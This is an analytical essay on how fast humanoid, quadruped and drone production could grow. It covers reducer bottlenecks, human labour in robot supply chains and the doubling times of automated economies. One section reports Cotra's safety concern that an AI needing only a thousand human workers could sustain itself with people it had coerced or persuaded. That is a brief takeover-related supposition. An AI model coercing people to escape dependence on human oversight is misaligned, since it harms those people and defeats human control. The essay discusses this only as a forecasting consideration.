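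For humanoids, Denain and Rivière imagine that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when companies are making 200,000 a year and production is doubling every nine months. Counterpoint's recent third-quarter count is consistent with that starting point. It is equivalent to about 64,000 a year, which would grow to almost 230,000 by the end of 2027 if production doubled every nine months. Three years of accelerated growth would then bring production to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

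The top of that range requires production to grow about 5.5-fold every year for three years, faster than any of the wartime industries grew. The method multiplies an already very fast trend by a wartime acceleration, and there may be a limit to how quickly any factory system can expand. Using the wartime growth rates directly avoids compounding the two. If humanoid production grew as fast as Soviet tank production did after the shock, it would reach about 1.4 million a year by the end of 2030. It would reach 4.4 million at the growth rate of US fighter plane production and 18 million at that of US tank production.

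Robot production may grow more slowly or more quickly than wartime production did. Governments could order car companies to make tanks, but they are unlikely to order companies to make household robots. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so companies would have more money and stronger reasons to remove obstacles to production.

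### Building the factories

Denain and Rivière also estimate production growth from the bottom up, starting with factories. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, which is close to the fastest a company could hope for. Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months. In the West a new plant takes two years or more, but companies can avoid that delay by converting an old one. Ford switched its Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months.

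Ordinary projects are slower. Unitree plans to spend two years building a factory in China that would make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 quadrupeds a year, according to Gasgoo. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take more than 130 factories of that size.

Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, the factory where Agility makes its Digit robot, to estimate how much floor space it would take to make 10 million humanoids a year. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a typical car factory. At RoboFab's assumed rate, that output would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

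RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so even the reduced target is at least 12 times its output. The similarity to car factories makes the figure more credible. If it is roughly right, floor space won't be the main obstacle, since the car industry already has about eight times as much.

Staffing could be harder than Denain and Rivière suggest. Based on battery and car factories, they estimate that 40,000 people would build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 would run them. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with as many workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect large factories to need fewer workers per robot, but the number would have to be less than a sixth of RoboFab's to fit their range.

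### Why reducers set the limit

A factory can't finish a robot without all its parts, so the scarcest one sets the limit. If the world makes *S* of a part each year and each robot needs *n*, the most robots it can make is

$$R = \min_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

where *i* runs over all the parts. Denain and Rivière did this calculation for the main components of a humanoid and found that reducers are the scarcest. Their humanoid uses six planetary reducers, in joints that carry heavy loads such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second each year. Both are enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the number made in 2025.

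That ceiling assumes that humanoids get every reducer, but other machines need them too. A quadruped uses about four planetary reducers, so if quadrupeds got half the supply, that half would be enough for 375,000 of them, and the other half would be enough for only 250,000 humanoids.

Reducer production can grow much faster than chip production because the parts need precision of micrometres, not nanometres, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are expanding aggressively and accept lower profits than the established Japanese ones. They also work close to their suppliers and customers, which lets them improve designs quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged suddenly, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million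 a year.

Design changes could also raise or lower the limit on robot production. A robot on wheels needs no reducers for hips, knees and ankles, while more dexterous hands need extra reducers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the latest Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if most companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Finger reducers are much smaller than the others, so existing suppliers might not be able to make enough of them. Robots for warehouses and light manufacturing could avoid the problem by using simple grippers.

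### The next shortages

Once reducers were plentiful, other parts would run short. The world now makes enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, for 1.25 million humanoids a year. It makes enough planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, for 1.5 million, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. These estimates are probably too low, because public data on the production of such parts are scarce. But if they are roughly right, making 10 million humanoids a year would take eight times as many torque sensors and encoders as the world now makes, and more than twice as many servo motors. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are much less of a concern.

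Denain and Rivière publish no ceiling for the rare-earth magnets used in many electric motors. But the servo motors that companies already make contain their magnets, so based on the pair's motor figure, magnets shouldn't limit production below about 4.5 million humanoids a year, if humanoids could use all of those motors. Above that level, motor makers would need more magnets, and it is unclear whether they could get them.

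World totals can also hide shortages at particular companies. Tesla's suppliers fell behind at several hundred robots a week, while the world was making enough reducers for almost 10,000 a week. A company that designs its own hands and actuators can't simply buy standard parts, so it has to wait for its suppliers to build new production lines.

### Epoch AI's result

Denain and Rivière combine these limits to estimate the annual rate of production by the end of 2030, assuming a demand shock at the end of 2027.

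| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. The shortage of reducers would also take a year or two to ease.

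The lower humanoid range is cautious because it equals the number of robots that reducer makers could support by 2030 under their current plans, without any shock. Reaching it from 200,000 a year would require output to double every 9 to 12 months, which is slower than recent growth. Reaching 5 to 10 million would require doubling every 6 to 8 months, which is close to the recent pace but at a scale hundreds of times larger.

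These estimates assume the shock happens. IDC's forecast of 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030 is for what customers will actually buy, so it can be lower than these estimates without contradicting them. Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out any help from robots or advanced AI.

### Todd's estimate from car factories

Todd reaches a number about a hundred times higher by asking what would happen if car companies switched to making robots, as they switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg. Todd assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg and that factories could make half as much weight in robots as in cars:

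$$\frac{90 \text{ million} \times 1{,}500 \text{ kg} \times 0.5}{80 \text{ kg}} \approx 844 \text{ million}$$

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks companies might reach that rate in under five years. To the objection that people would still want cars, Todd replies that converting half the factories would give about half a billion robots a year.

If companies can't use car factories, Todd expects the expansion to take much longer. If production starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles annually, as Tesla's car production did in many years, it takes about 17 years to reach a billion a year. Starting from the 50,000 or so humanoids expected in 2026 shortens this to about 14 years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in history.

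Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposed a similar timescale in a comment on Todd's estimate. Kokotajlo guessed that if countries treated humanoids as the key to winning a world war, production might grow from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years, even without superintelligence. With superintelligence in charge, the same growth might take about one year.

Kokotajlo's evidence for the five-year figure supports a much lower number. By Kokotajlo's rough reading of the data, production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in the first year or two of the war and then roughly doubled each year. Two years of tenfold growth would take robot production from 10,000 to a million a year, and three years of doubling would take it to 8 million. Starting from 50,000 would give 40 million. Reaching a billion from 10,000 would require tenfold growth in all five years, which, as Todd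 replied, the wartime economy didn't quite achieve. No historical case supports the one-year figure for superintelligence, which depends on how much faster a superintelligence could get factories and suppliers to work.

### Suppliers and precision assembly

Commenting on Todd's article, a reader with detailed knowledge of factories objected that the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on regions of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own, and a shortage of one memory chip can stop production. The reader also argued that an electric car is a simple product, like a skateboard with seats, whereas a humanoid has many joints that must fit together with very small tolerances. Each robot would need testing and calibration, which takes time however large the factory is. The reader thought surgical robots and chip-making equipment were better comparisons than cars, and expected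 the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

The last part of the reader's objection, that companies still made such machines by hand in laboratories, is out of date. AgiBot and Unitree have since made almost 40,000 humanoids between them, and IDC puts the average price below $30,000. Most of those robots are simpler than one that could replace a worker, especially in the hands, but they show that companies can assemble and calibrate humanoids in large numbers.

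Kokotajlo argued that cars and humanoids are fairly similar, since both need batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, and a humanoid doesn't need the giant casting presses that some car makers use. This is a good reason to think car companies could learn to assemble robots. But the similarity doesn't extend to reducers, because a humanoid needs dozens of precise ones and car factories' suppliers don't make nearly that many.

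Building a billion robots a year would take about 60% of the battery capacity that the world already produces each year. At 0.3 kW, Todd's figure for Optimus, a robot needs 1.2 kWh to run for four hours, so a billion robots would need 1.2 billion kWh of batteries. That would seriously strain supply, but much less than the tenfold increase in lithium production suggested in the discussion of Todd's estimate.

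### Where the hundredfold gap comes from

The two estimates differ mostly because they measure capacity differently. AI has little to do with the gap, since both assume robots good enough to create enormous demand. The table below starts with Todd's calculation and replaces its assumptions one at a time with Denain and Rivière's.

| Assumption | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Car factories make half their current weight in robots | 844 million |
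| A robot takes up about as much factory space as a car | 81 million |
| Reducer production grows 30-fold | 15 million |
| Reducer production grows 10- to 20-fold | 5 to 10 million |

The capacity needed to build one car could produce more than nine robots if measured by weight, but slightly less than one if measured by floor space. Weight is the worse measure because much of a car's weight is in large metal parts that a press can shape in seconds, while much of the work in a robot goes into small joints. The floor-space estimate may be too pessimistic, since a finished humanoid is far smaller than a car, and it depends on a target that RoboFab hasn't met.

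Reducers account for most of the remaining gap. Todd's 844 million robots would need about 5 billion planetary reducers a year, almost 1,700 times current production. To get there in five years, reducer makers would have to increase output about 4.4-fold every year. US tank and synthetic rubber production grew that fast in wartime, but Todd's estimate requires such growth for five years in a row. Reducer makers would also have to build their own machine tools or wait for someone else to make them. A new type of actuator that needs no precision reducer would remove this obstacle and bring the answer closer to Todd's.

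The two extra years in Todd's estimate explain less of the difference. If production reached 5 to 10 million robots a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled annually, it would be 20 to 40 million a year two years later. Todd's figure would still be at least 20 times higher.

### From annual production to a workforce

Even if annual production grows very fast, building up a large stock of robots takes time. If production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, companies would make about 7.5 million over those three years. That is less than a tenth of the number needed to take over most physical work, even if none wore out.

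If production stayed at 10 million robots a year, the total would reach 100 million in about nine more years. If production kept doubling every year, it would take about three. But if robots lasted only three years, constant production would never reach 100 million, because the stock would level off at 30 million, when each year's new robots only replaced the ones that had worn out.

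## Finding where robot production still needs people

Denain and Rivière's production estimates assume that people staff the factories. The fifth condition is much stricter because it requires every stage, from the mine to the repair shop, to run with nobody there. Planned Obsolescence's test of how much a sector would produce without people can't show gradual progress towards this, because a plant fails it whether it needs one technician or a thousand. So a forecaster also has to look at what people do at each stage.

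People still do some jobs in robot production because no machine can do them, and others because human labor is cheaper than the machine. If robots become cheap, the second kind of job could disappear quickly.

### Ore, steel, magnets and chips

A humanoid contains 40 to 50 motors or more, according to an engineer quoted in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026). The motors need copper wire, thin electrical steel (about 10 kg per robot) and often rare-earth magnets. Machines do most of the digging, crushing and smelting, and some mines use driverless trucks. People maintain the equipment and deal with whatever goes wrong. They do broadly the same work in magnet production, where furnaces and presses form the magnets from powdered alloy.

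Some of the human work at this stage is research. One Chinese steelmaker's engineers ran more than 600 formulation tests in a year to develop a 0.2 mm steel sheet for robot motors. AI could plan such tests long before robots could run the steelworks.

Lee expects that machines already do most routine tasks in chip plants and that people are there mainly to fix equipment. But Lee and Cotra were both guessing, and Cotra would like someone to find out how automated production is at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

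Robots have started doing some routine work in electronics factories. AgiBot's robots made 2,283 pick-and-place movements on a production line without an error, at about 310 units an hour, according to the Pudong government's *From stage to factory floor* (2026). If each movement handled one unit, that is a little over seven hours of work. A line that averaged one error every two and a half hours could still have an error-free run of that length, so this result doesn't show that the line could operate without a person on call.

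### Gears, motors and joints

Making robot parts is more automated than assembling robots. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, uses robots to load the machine tools that cut its robot parts. The company says in *Introduction of Factories* that these plants can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. Robots also do every step of assembling and testing its servo amplifiers, which power the motors. Workers still help assemble spindles and heavy units, alongside robot arms designed to be safe near people.

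The Shanghai company Eyou (also written Yiyou) makes complete joints, each with a motor, a reducer and a position sensor. Engineers used to assemble and adjust them by hand. Eyou's new line makes one every 70 seconds, according to Gasgoo's *Crossing the Million-Unit Mark, Zeroing in on a 0.01% Yield Rate* (2026). The Pudong government's *World's first automated robot joints production line launched in Pudong* (2026) calls the process fully automated and gives a capacity of 100,000 joints a year, enough for only 2,500 to 5,000 humanoids with 20 to 40 joints each. Eyou hopes to ship over 400,000 joints in 2026, so it would have to run the line almost around the clock or make most of them elsewhere.

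Eyou is automating mainly to improve quality. Its founder says manual lines can't get below about one defect in 1,000 joints, and the new line aims for one in 10,000. For a robot with 30 joints, reaching that target would cut the chance of at least one bad joint from 3% to 0.3%. Gasgoo adds that automation doesn't save much money yet, because materials and development make up so much of the cost.

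That may help explain what the investor Josef Chen saw at Unitree. *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026) describes one or two automated lines in the building where Unitree makes actuators. On the rest of the floor, people worked old-fashioned machines that wind copper wire. Unitree's accounts for 2025 valued its machinery at only about $1.7 million, or about $50 for each robot it made that year. Eyou shows that machines can do much of this work, so the number of people at Unitree is a poor guide to how many a robot industry needs.

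Many other parts come from companies that mainly make other products. People's Daily Online's *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026) reports that makers of heated towel rails, small-appliance motors and phone parts now supply robot companies, though robot parts often account for less than 1% of their sales. Mapping the human work behind a robot therefore means looking inside many factories that are not usually considered robot factories.

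### Assembly and calibration

UBTECH, a Chinese humanoid maker, opened a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026 under the slogan "robots making robots". According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTECH's own humanoids work with human operators to unstack crates and to load and carry parts, while robot arms, lifting aids and driverless carts help with final assembly.

Software does much of the planning. UBTECH and Siemens built a simulated copy of the workshop to test the layout before installing it, and another program now schedules production and tracks every part. These tools replace some of the work of planners and clerks, but they don't assemble robots.

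Each robot has more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, according to 张 and 刘 (2026), in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*. If each screw took five seconds, driving them all would take almost three hours, and finishing a robot every ten minutes would require about 17 people or machines driving screws at once. UBTECH has installed a system that supplies the right screws and controls how tightly they go in. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of tests, according to Le Quotidien du Peuple en ligne's *« Des robots qui construisent des robots »* (2026). At one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 would be under test at any time.

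At a plant in Foshan, southern China, that can make 10,000 humanoids a year, technicians assemble each robot's body, connect the wiring and calibrate the sensors, with help from automated equipment. Driverless carts bring the parts to their workstations. A storage cabinet checks a worker's identity before it opens, and weighs its contents so that it can detect a single missing washer. At the end of the line, a technician gives each robot a firm push to test its balance.

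Calibration is hard to automate partly because the industry has no common standards for parts. Li Deping, an AI researcher at Jinan University, told People's Daily Online that each model needs its own settings for movement and force. Standard parts would make calibration easier to automate without any advance in AI. Simpler designs also help. Figure redesigned its humanoid so that parts that once took over a week to cut by machine can now be moulded in under 20 seconds.

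Some of Figure's robots still need work when they reach the end of the production line. Figure demonstrated a rate of one robot an hour, up from one a day, across more than 150 workstations. Just over 80% of the robots passed the final tests on the first attempt. At one robot an hour, that could mean a faulty robot to diagnose and fix every five or six hours.

### Delivery, installation and repair

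Eyou sends its joints to robot makers by ordinary courier. Driverless trucks could eventually replace the drivers, but Lee expects people would still unload the trucks.

Installing a robot takes skilled work too. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running in a factory, but only one to two weeks for each copy, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Most of the four months apparently went into solving problems that did not have to be solved again for each copy. A new kind of job would presumably take months again.

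Robots will need repairs for as long as they operate. If hands last six weeks, as Tesla's reportedly did, a million robots would need about 17 million replacement hands a year. Fitting them would take over 4,000 full-time technicians, at half an hour per hand. That is a small workforce for a million robots, but the technicians would have to be spread across every place where the robots worked. Figure has built software that can trace a fault within minutes, but the broken part still has to be replaced.

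### Announcements and what followed

Companies often announce that robots are building things well before the robots do much of the work.

| Company | Announcement | What has run |
|---|---|---|
| Figure, at BMW | A "fleet" was doing "end-to-end operations" (February 2025) | At first, one robot practising outside production hours; later, over 90,000 parts loaded in more than 1,250 hours |
| Figure, at its own plant | Humanoids would help to build humanoids in 2025 | Fixed machines for greasing gearboxes and testing battery cells |
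| Unitree | A video of a humanoid doing assembly was "an actual deployment" | A pilot, in a company whose assembly is "currently mainly manual" |
| UBTECH | Robots make robots, with capacity for over 10,000 a year | Humanoids move materials; the company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 |
| Foshan plant | An automated line that makes a robot every 30 minutes | Technicians assemble, wire, calibrate and test |

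A BMW spokesperson corrected the first claim (Fortune, 2025). Unitree's more modest description comes from its own prospectus, which the company is legally required to make accurate. Figure promised robot-built robots in *BotQ*, but its 2026 account of the same plant doesn't mention any humanoids on the line. Qiu (2026), in *Automated humanoids production line in place*, called the Foshan line "automated" in April, but the word seems to have referred mainly to scheduling and transporting parts.

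The BMW case is also a reason not to dismiss such claims altogether, because Figure's robots did go on to do months of real work there, although their only task was loading sheet metal. Loading is also the most common job for humanoids elsewhere. Nearly 20 of them now load and unload a production line at a car-parts factory in Hangzhou, according to Ecns.cn's *Humanoid robots join the workforce at auto parts factory in Hangzhou* (2026).

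### AI managers with human workers

AI could raise production before robots can do these jobs, by telling people how to do them better. Forethought imagines workers wearing phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI would watch the work, advise each person in real time, look for improvements across the whole factory and adjust everyone's plans when something ran late. Early versions of some of this exist, though they follow procedures that people designed. FANUC's software monitors assembly and gives instructions for each task, and the cabinets in Foshan control which parts a worker can take.

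Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought note, estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold:

$$2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12 \approx 10$$

The first 2 is for more productive workers, based on studies in which the best workers in a company produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The 3 is for better organisation, because top companies are about three times as productive as the average company. The last 2 is for office workers who move into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

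All three factors are weakly supported. The best workers may be stronger or more experienced, and advice through an earpiece can't fully make up for that. Top companies may also have better machines. They probably employ more of the best workers too, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts part of that advantage twice. For the third factor, Davidson and Hadshar say only that the gain "could easily" be twofold. If each of the three gains were half as large, the total would be 4.5 instead of 12.

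The tenfold estimate also depends on having enough machines and materials to keep the extra workers busy. Better advice won't make Eyou's line produce a joint in under 70 seconds, and doubling a steelworks' staff doesn't double its furnace capacity. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a "rough research note" and say they are uncertain how large the gains would be. The estimate is better read as an optimistic guess than as a central forecast.

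The effect on skills may matter more for self-sufficiency. An AI that knew how to do a job could direct someone with no training, so an AI that still needed people for manual work might no longer need human experts. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

### Who does the last tasks

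Lee expects employers to keep pairing specialised machines with people who bring parts and do repairs, even when the machines do 95% to 99% of a job. A company could then expand by adding more of both, and would have little reason to pay for a machine that could do the last 1%.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks, many of them at around the same time. She compares this with software, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, using methods made for each. Developers later automated coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training one kind of model on a very broad range of text. Physical work has so far been automated in the same way as arithmetic and chess, with a different machine for each job.

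Factories in 2026 offer some support to both. Humanoids in Liuzhou and Hangzhou now bring parts to machines, which is the job Lee leaves to people. But assembly, wiring and calibration make up much more than the last 1% of the work. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) also reports executives saying that humanoids still struggle when a task departs from their programmed routine. Handling those departures is a large part of the remaining workers' job.

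Lee and Cotra would also look for different signs of progress. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would count as progress any machine that took over part of the supply chain, whatever its shape.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He suggests that the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

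Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this knowledge through reinforcement learning before it was needed, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra also suggests that AI could become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubted that profit would motivate companies to replace the workers, since doing so would save on salaries but might not make the plant run any faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more plants, since she expects demand for AI chips to outgrow what TSMC can supply. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added that companies trying to build chip plants in the United States struggle to find enough trained people. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable and that people will try to automate the work for this reason.

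His thought experiment is also harsher than what is likely to happen, because it removes all the experts at once. Gradual automation would leave them in place to demonstrate, answer questions and correct mistakes. But trial and error is expensive in a working chip plant, where a bad setting can ruin a batch of wafers. Cotra's first reply is therefore stronger for knowledge that AI can pick up by watching, such as how a technician responds to a common fault, than for knowledge of how to handle faults that occur once in several years.

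### Rare jobs in distant places

Collier also asked about everything further up the supply chain, where companies have less reason to train AI for each odd job. Few of the towel-rail makers, for example, would develop a special robot for 1% of their sales. Cotra's answer is again general-purpose robots, which a company could buy without developing anything.

Lee thinks there are too many such jobs in too many places. People cut down trees, climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there. When Cotra suggested that an AI population with millions of robots might need only thousands of people, Lee said it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions.

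The number of people needed can depend heavily on where the work is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 sites each need a person for 1% of the time, at unpredictable moments. The work adds up to about 420 full-time jobs. But if each site must have someone present around the clock, it needs about four people on rotating shifts, or roughly 42,000 in all. A general-purpose robot kept at each site could replace them even if it was slow and mostly idle, provided that it could handle whatever went wrong. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether a robot could do that.

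### Counting the people AI depends on

Cotra guesses that the world's AI systems now need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She proposes mapping the whole supply chain, recording what people and machines do at each step, and tracking how many people could die without affecting the AI. The number of people needed matters for safety because an AI that needed a million would have to keep much of an economy going, whereas one that needed a thousand might manage with people it had coerced or persuaded.

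Payrolls don't show how many people robot production still needs, because they include people whom machines could replace, such as Unitree's winders. Planned Obsolescence expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people help here and there, and nobody is sure whether those people are essential. The best evidence would come from plants that ran without people. FANUC's unmanned nights and weekends provide some of this evidence, and it would also be useful to record how long such a plant could run before someone had to restock or repair it.

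### How far a fixed workforce can stretch

Even if some tasks always need people, production could grow a great deal first. Binder gives the example of an economy in which people must still do one task in 20. If *s* is the share of today's working hours that only people can do, the same workforce can support at most

$$\frac{1}{s}$$

times today's output. With *s* at 5%, the limit is 20 times. Suppose 1,000 people make 1,000 robots a month, and machines take over 95% of their hours. Fifty people can now do the rest. If the other 950 join them, the industry can make 20,000 robots a month, as long as it also has enough machines, energy and materials.

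In the example, every task takes equally long. If the one task in 20 took up a fifth of the working hours, the limit would be fivefold.

It also assumes that all 950 people can learn the remaining jobs. If only a tenth of them could, 145 people would be doing the jobs that 50 did originally, and output could not triple. AI that directed untrained workers would help if it knew how to do the jobs.

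Finally, the workers have to be where the jobs are. If ten of the 50 work at a remote mine and only ten more people will move there, the mine can at most double its output. Unless the industry finds another source of ore, its output can at most double too, however many people are free elsewhere.

Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold. This is plausible if output really can grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before people run short. But a shortage of people at one mine could leave time for only one doubling.

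## Calculating how fast automated factories could multiply

If machines took over every job in the supply chain, production would depend on how quickly existing factories, mines and power stations could build new ones, rather than on the number of workers. Forethought and Binder each estimate a doubling time of roughly a year. Both assume that AI and robots can already do the work, so their estimates cover how fast growth could be, not when it will start.

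### Dividing capital by output

The simplest method compares the value of a factory with the value of what it makes. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new machinery and buildings a year takes one year to make its own equivalent. If it makes only $500 million a year, it takes two. In general,

$$T = \frac{K}{Y}$$

where *K* is the value of the buildings and equipment, which economists call physical capital, and *Y* is the value of the new capital they make each year.

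Forethought applies this to US manufacturing in 2022. Manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of capital, and their value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and services from other companies, was about $2.6 trillion. Dividing capital by value added gives about two years. The note's summary table has the fraction upside down, which would give six months. The note also prints both figures in billions, but official data confirm that they are trillions. The capital was worth $5.46 trillion, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, and Opportimes (2026) cites Commerce Department data that put value added at $2.65 trillion.

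Two years is how long the original factories would take to make their own equivalent. But the new factories would start producing well before then, and their output would pay for still more factories. If all output goes straight back into new capital, the doubling time is

$$T_2 = \frac{K}{Y}\ln 2 \approx 0.69 \times 2.06 \approx 1.4 \text{ years.}$$

Forethought leaves out this compounding. Including it would shorten the doubling time by almost a third, though the gain would be smaller in practice because new factories take time to build. If each year's new capital started work only at the end of the year, doubling would take about 21 months.

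Forethought adjusts the two-year figure for other factors, including labour, which it puts at very roughly half of factories' costs. This fits the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees*, which gives $1.25 trillion for manufacturing in 2022, or 47% of value added. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, only $1.4 trillion a year would be left to reinvest, and *K*/*Y* would rise to almost four years. Forethought expects robots to be cheaper than that, and factories that run day and night to more than make up the difference. It then supposes that superhuman AI management could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less. That last factor is a guess, and without it the method gives about two years.

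Not all of this value added could go into new factories, either. CEIC's figures show that just over half of manufacturing capital belongs to makers of nondurable goods, such as food, medicines and petrol, whose plants can't make machinery like lathes. Factories also need mines and power stations, whose capital isn't in the $5.46 trillion and would have to double too.

### Comparing a robot's cost with its earnings

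Forethought's other method is to calculate how quickly a single humanoid robot would pay for itself. Forethought assumes that the robot replaces six manual workers. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year, so the robot does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

That is too fast for a growing robot population, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which the manufacturer might spread over ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in one year, the number of factories would too, and each robot's price would have to cover ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be extremely expensive. Forethought judges that neither problem matters much if doubling takes at least two years.

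Part of the reasoning for this contains a slip. Forethought says that a robot produces six times as much value in two years as in five months, which would cover factory costs five times as high. The correct factor is 4.8. But the conclusion survives, because the factory is only part of a robot's cost. If *f* is the share of today's price that pays for factories, the time *T* in which a robot covers its full cost satisfies

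$$240T = 100\left(1 - f + \frac{10f}{T}\right)$$

in thousands of dollars. This gives 13 months if *f* is a fifth, 19 months if it is half and just over two years if it is everything. Forethought then halves its range of one to two years, on the assumption that half of a robot's cost is human office work that AI could do almost for free.

The weak point of this method is the $240,000 figure, because customers would pay that much only while human workers were the alternative. Hundreds of millions of robots would compete with one another, and the price of their work would fall. Earnings also can't buy more robots unless someone produces the steel and motors to build them. Binder's robot pays for itself in six weeks, but Binder expects the economy that makes it to take about a year to double. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

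Forethought's final estimate of the doubling time is about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Over a decade, doubling every year would multiply the number of robots by about 1,000, while doubling every three years would multiply it by ten. Forethought expects relatively fast doubling partly because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. That precedent may be too optimistic, since smartphone makers could draw workers, metal and electricity from a far larger economy, which isn't possible when the whole economy has to double.

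### Binder's input-output tables

Binder avoids these problems by tracing what each industry needs from the others, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. An input-output table lists, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter buys and how much aluminium an aircraft maker buys. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. Binder uses the US government's 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set, which cover 402 industries.

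In 1945, Leontief used input-output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points, but the economy of the late 1940s was changing far more slowly than the one Binder describes.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Suppose every industry grows at the same rate *g* and the economy reinvests everything. Then each industry's output has to equal what the others use up plus what they add to their capital:

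$$x_i = \sum_j (a_{ij} + g\,b_{ij})\,x_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the yearly output of industry *i*. For each unit that industry *j* makes per year, it uses up *a*ᵢⱼ of product *i*, including replacements for worn-out equipment, and needs *b*ᵢⱼ of product *i* installed as capital. The maximum growth rate is the highest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies all the equations.

An invented economy with two industries, a steelworks and a machine shop, illustrates the calculation. Both use the same kind of machine, which contains two tonnes of steel. Each machine can make four tonnes of steel a year in the steelworks or one new machine a year in the machine shop.

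Suppose there are 300 machines. If 100 of them work in the steelworks, they make 400 tonnes of steel a year, which is what the other 200 need to make 200 new machines. The stock of machines therefore grows at a rate of two-thirds a year. No other split gives faster growth. With 200 machines in the steelworks, steel piles up because the remaining 100 can make only 100 new machines. With 50 in the steelworks, there is only enough steel for 100 new machines.

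The same answer comes from adding up the work that goes into one new machine. Its steel takes half a year of one machine's time, and its assembly takes a year, so

$$g = \frac{1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67 \text{ per year,}$$

and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by 0.67, or about 12 months.

Building delays lower the growth rate. If new machines take *L* years to start work, the ones that start today came from a smaller stock of machines *L* years ago. The growth rate then satisfies

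$$g = g_0\,e^{-gL}$$

where *g*₀ is the rate without delays. The table shows how this and other changes would affect the example.

| Change to the example | Doubling time of the stock of machines |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Machines run for twice as many hours | 6 months |
| 10% of machines wear out each year | 15 months |
| New machines take six months to start work | 16 months |
| New machines take two years to start work | 25 months |
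| Steelworks make a quarter as much per machine | 25 months |
| Half the new machines go to making consumer goods | 25 months |

In the example, if steel production were four times as slow, the growth rate would only halve, because the economy can move machines from assembly into steel. This weakens the common objection that the slowest industry would set the pace for all the others. The objection is stronger for an industry that can't expand at all, perhaps because only a handful of people know how to build a crucial tool.

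### What Binder finds and leaves out

Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Even with construction delays, the doubling time stays well under two years.

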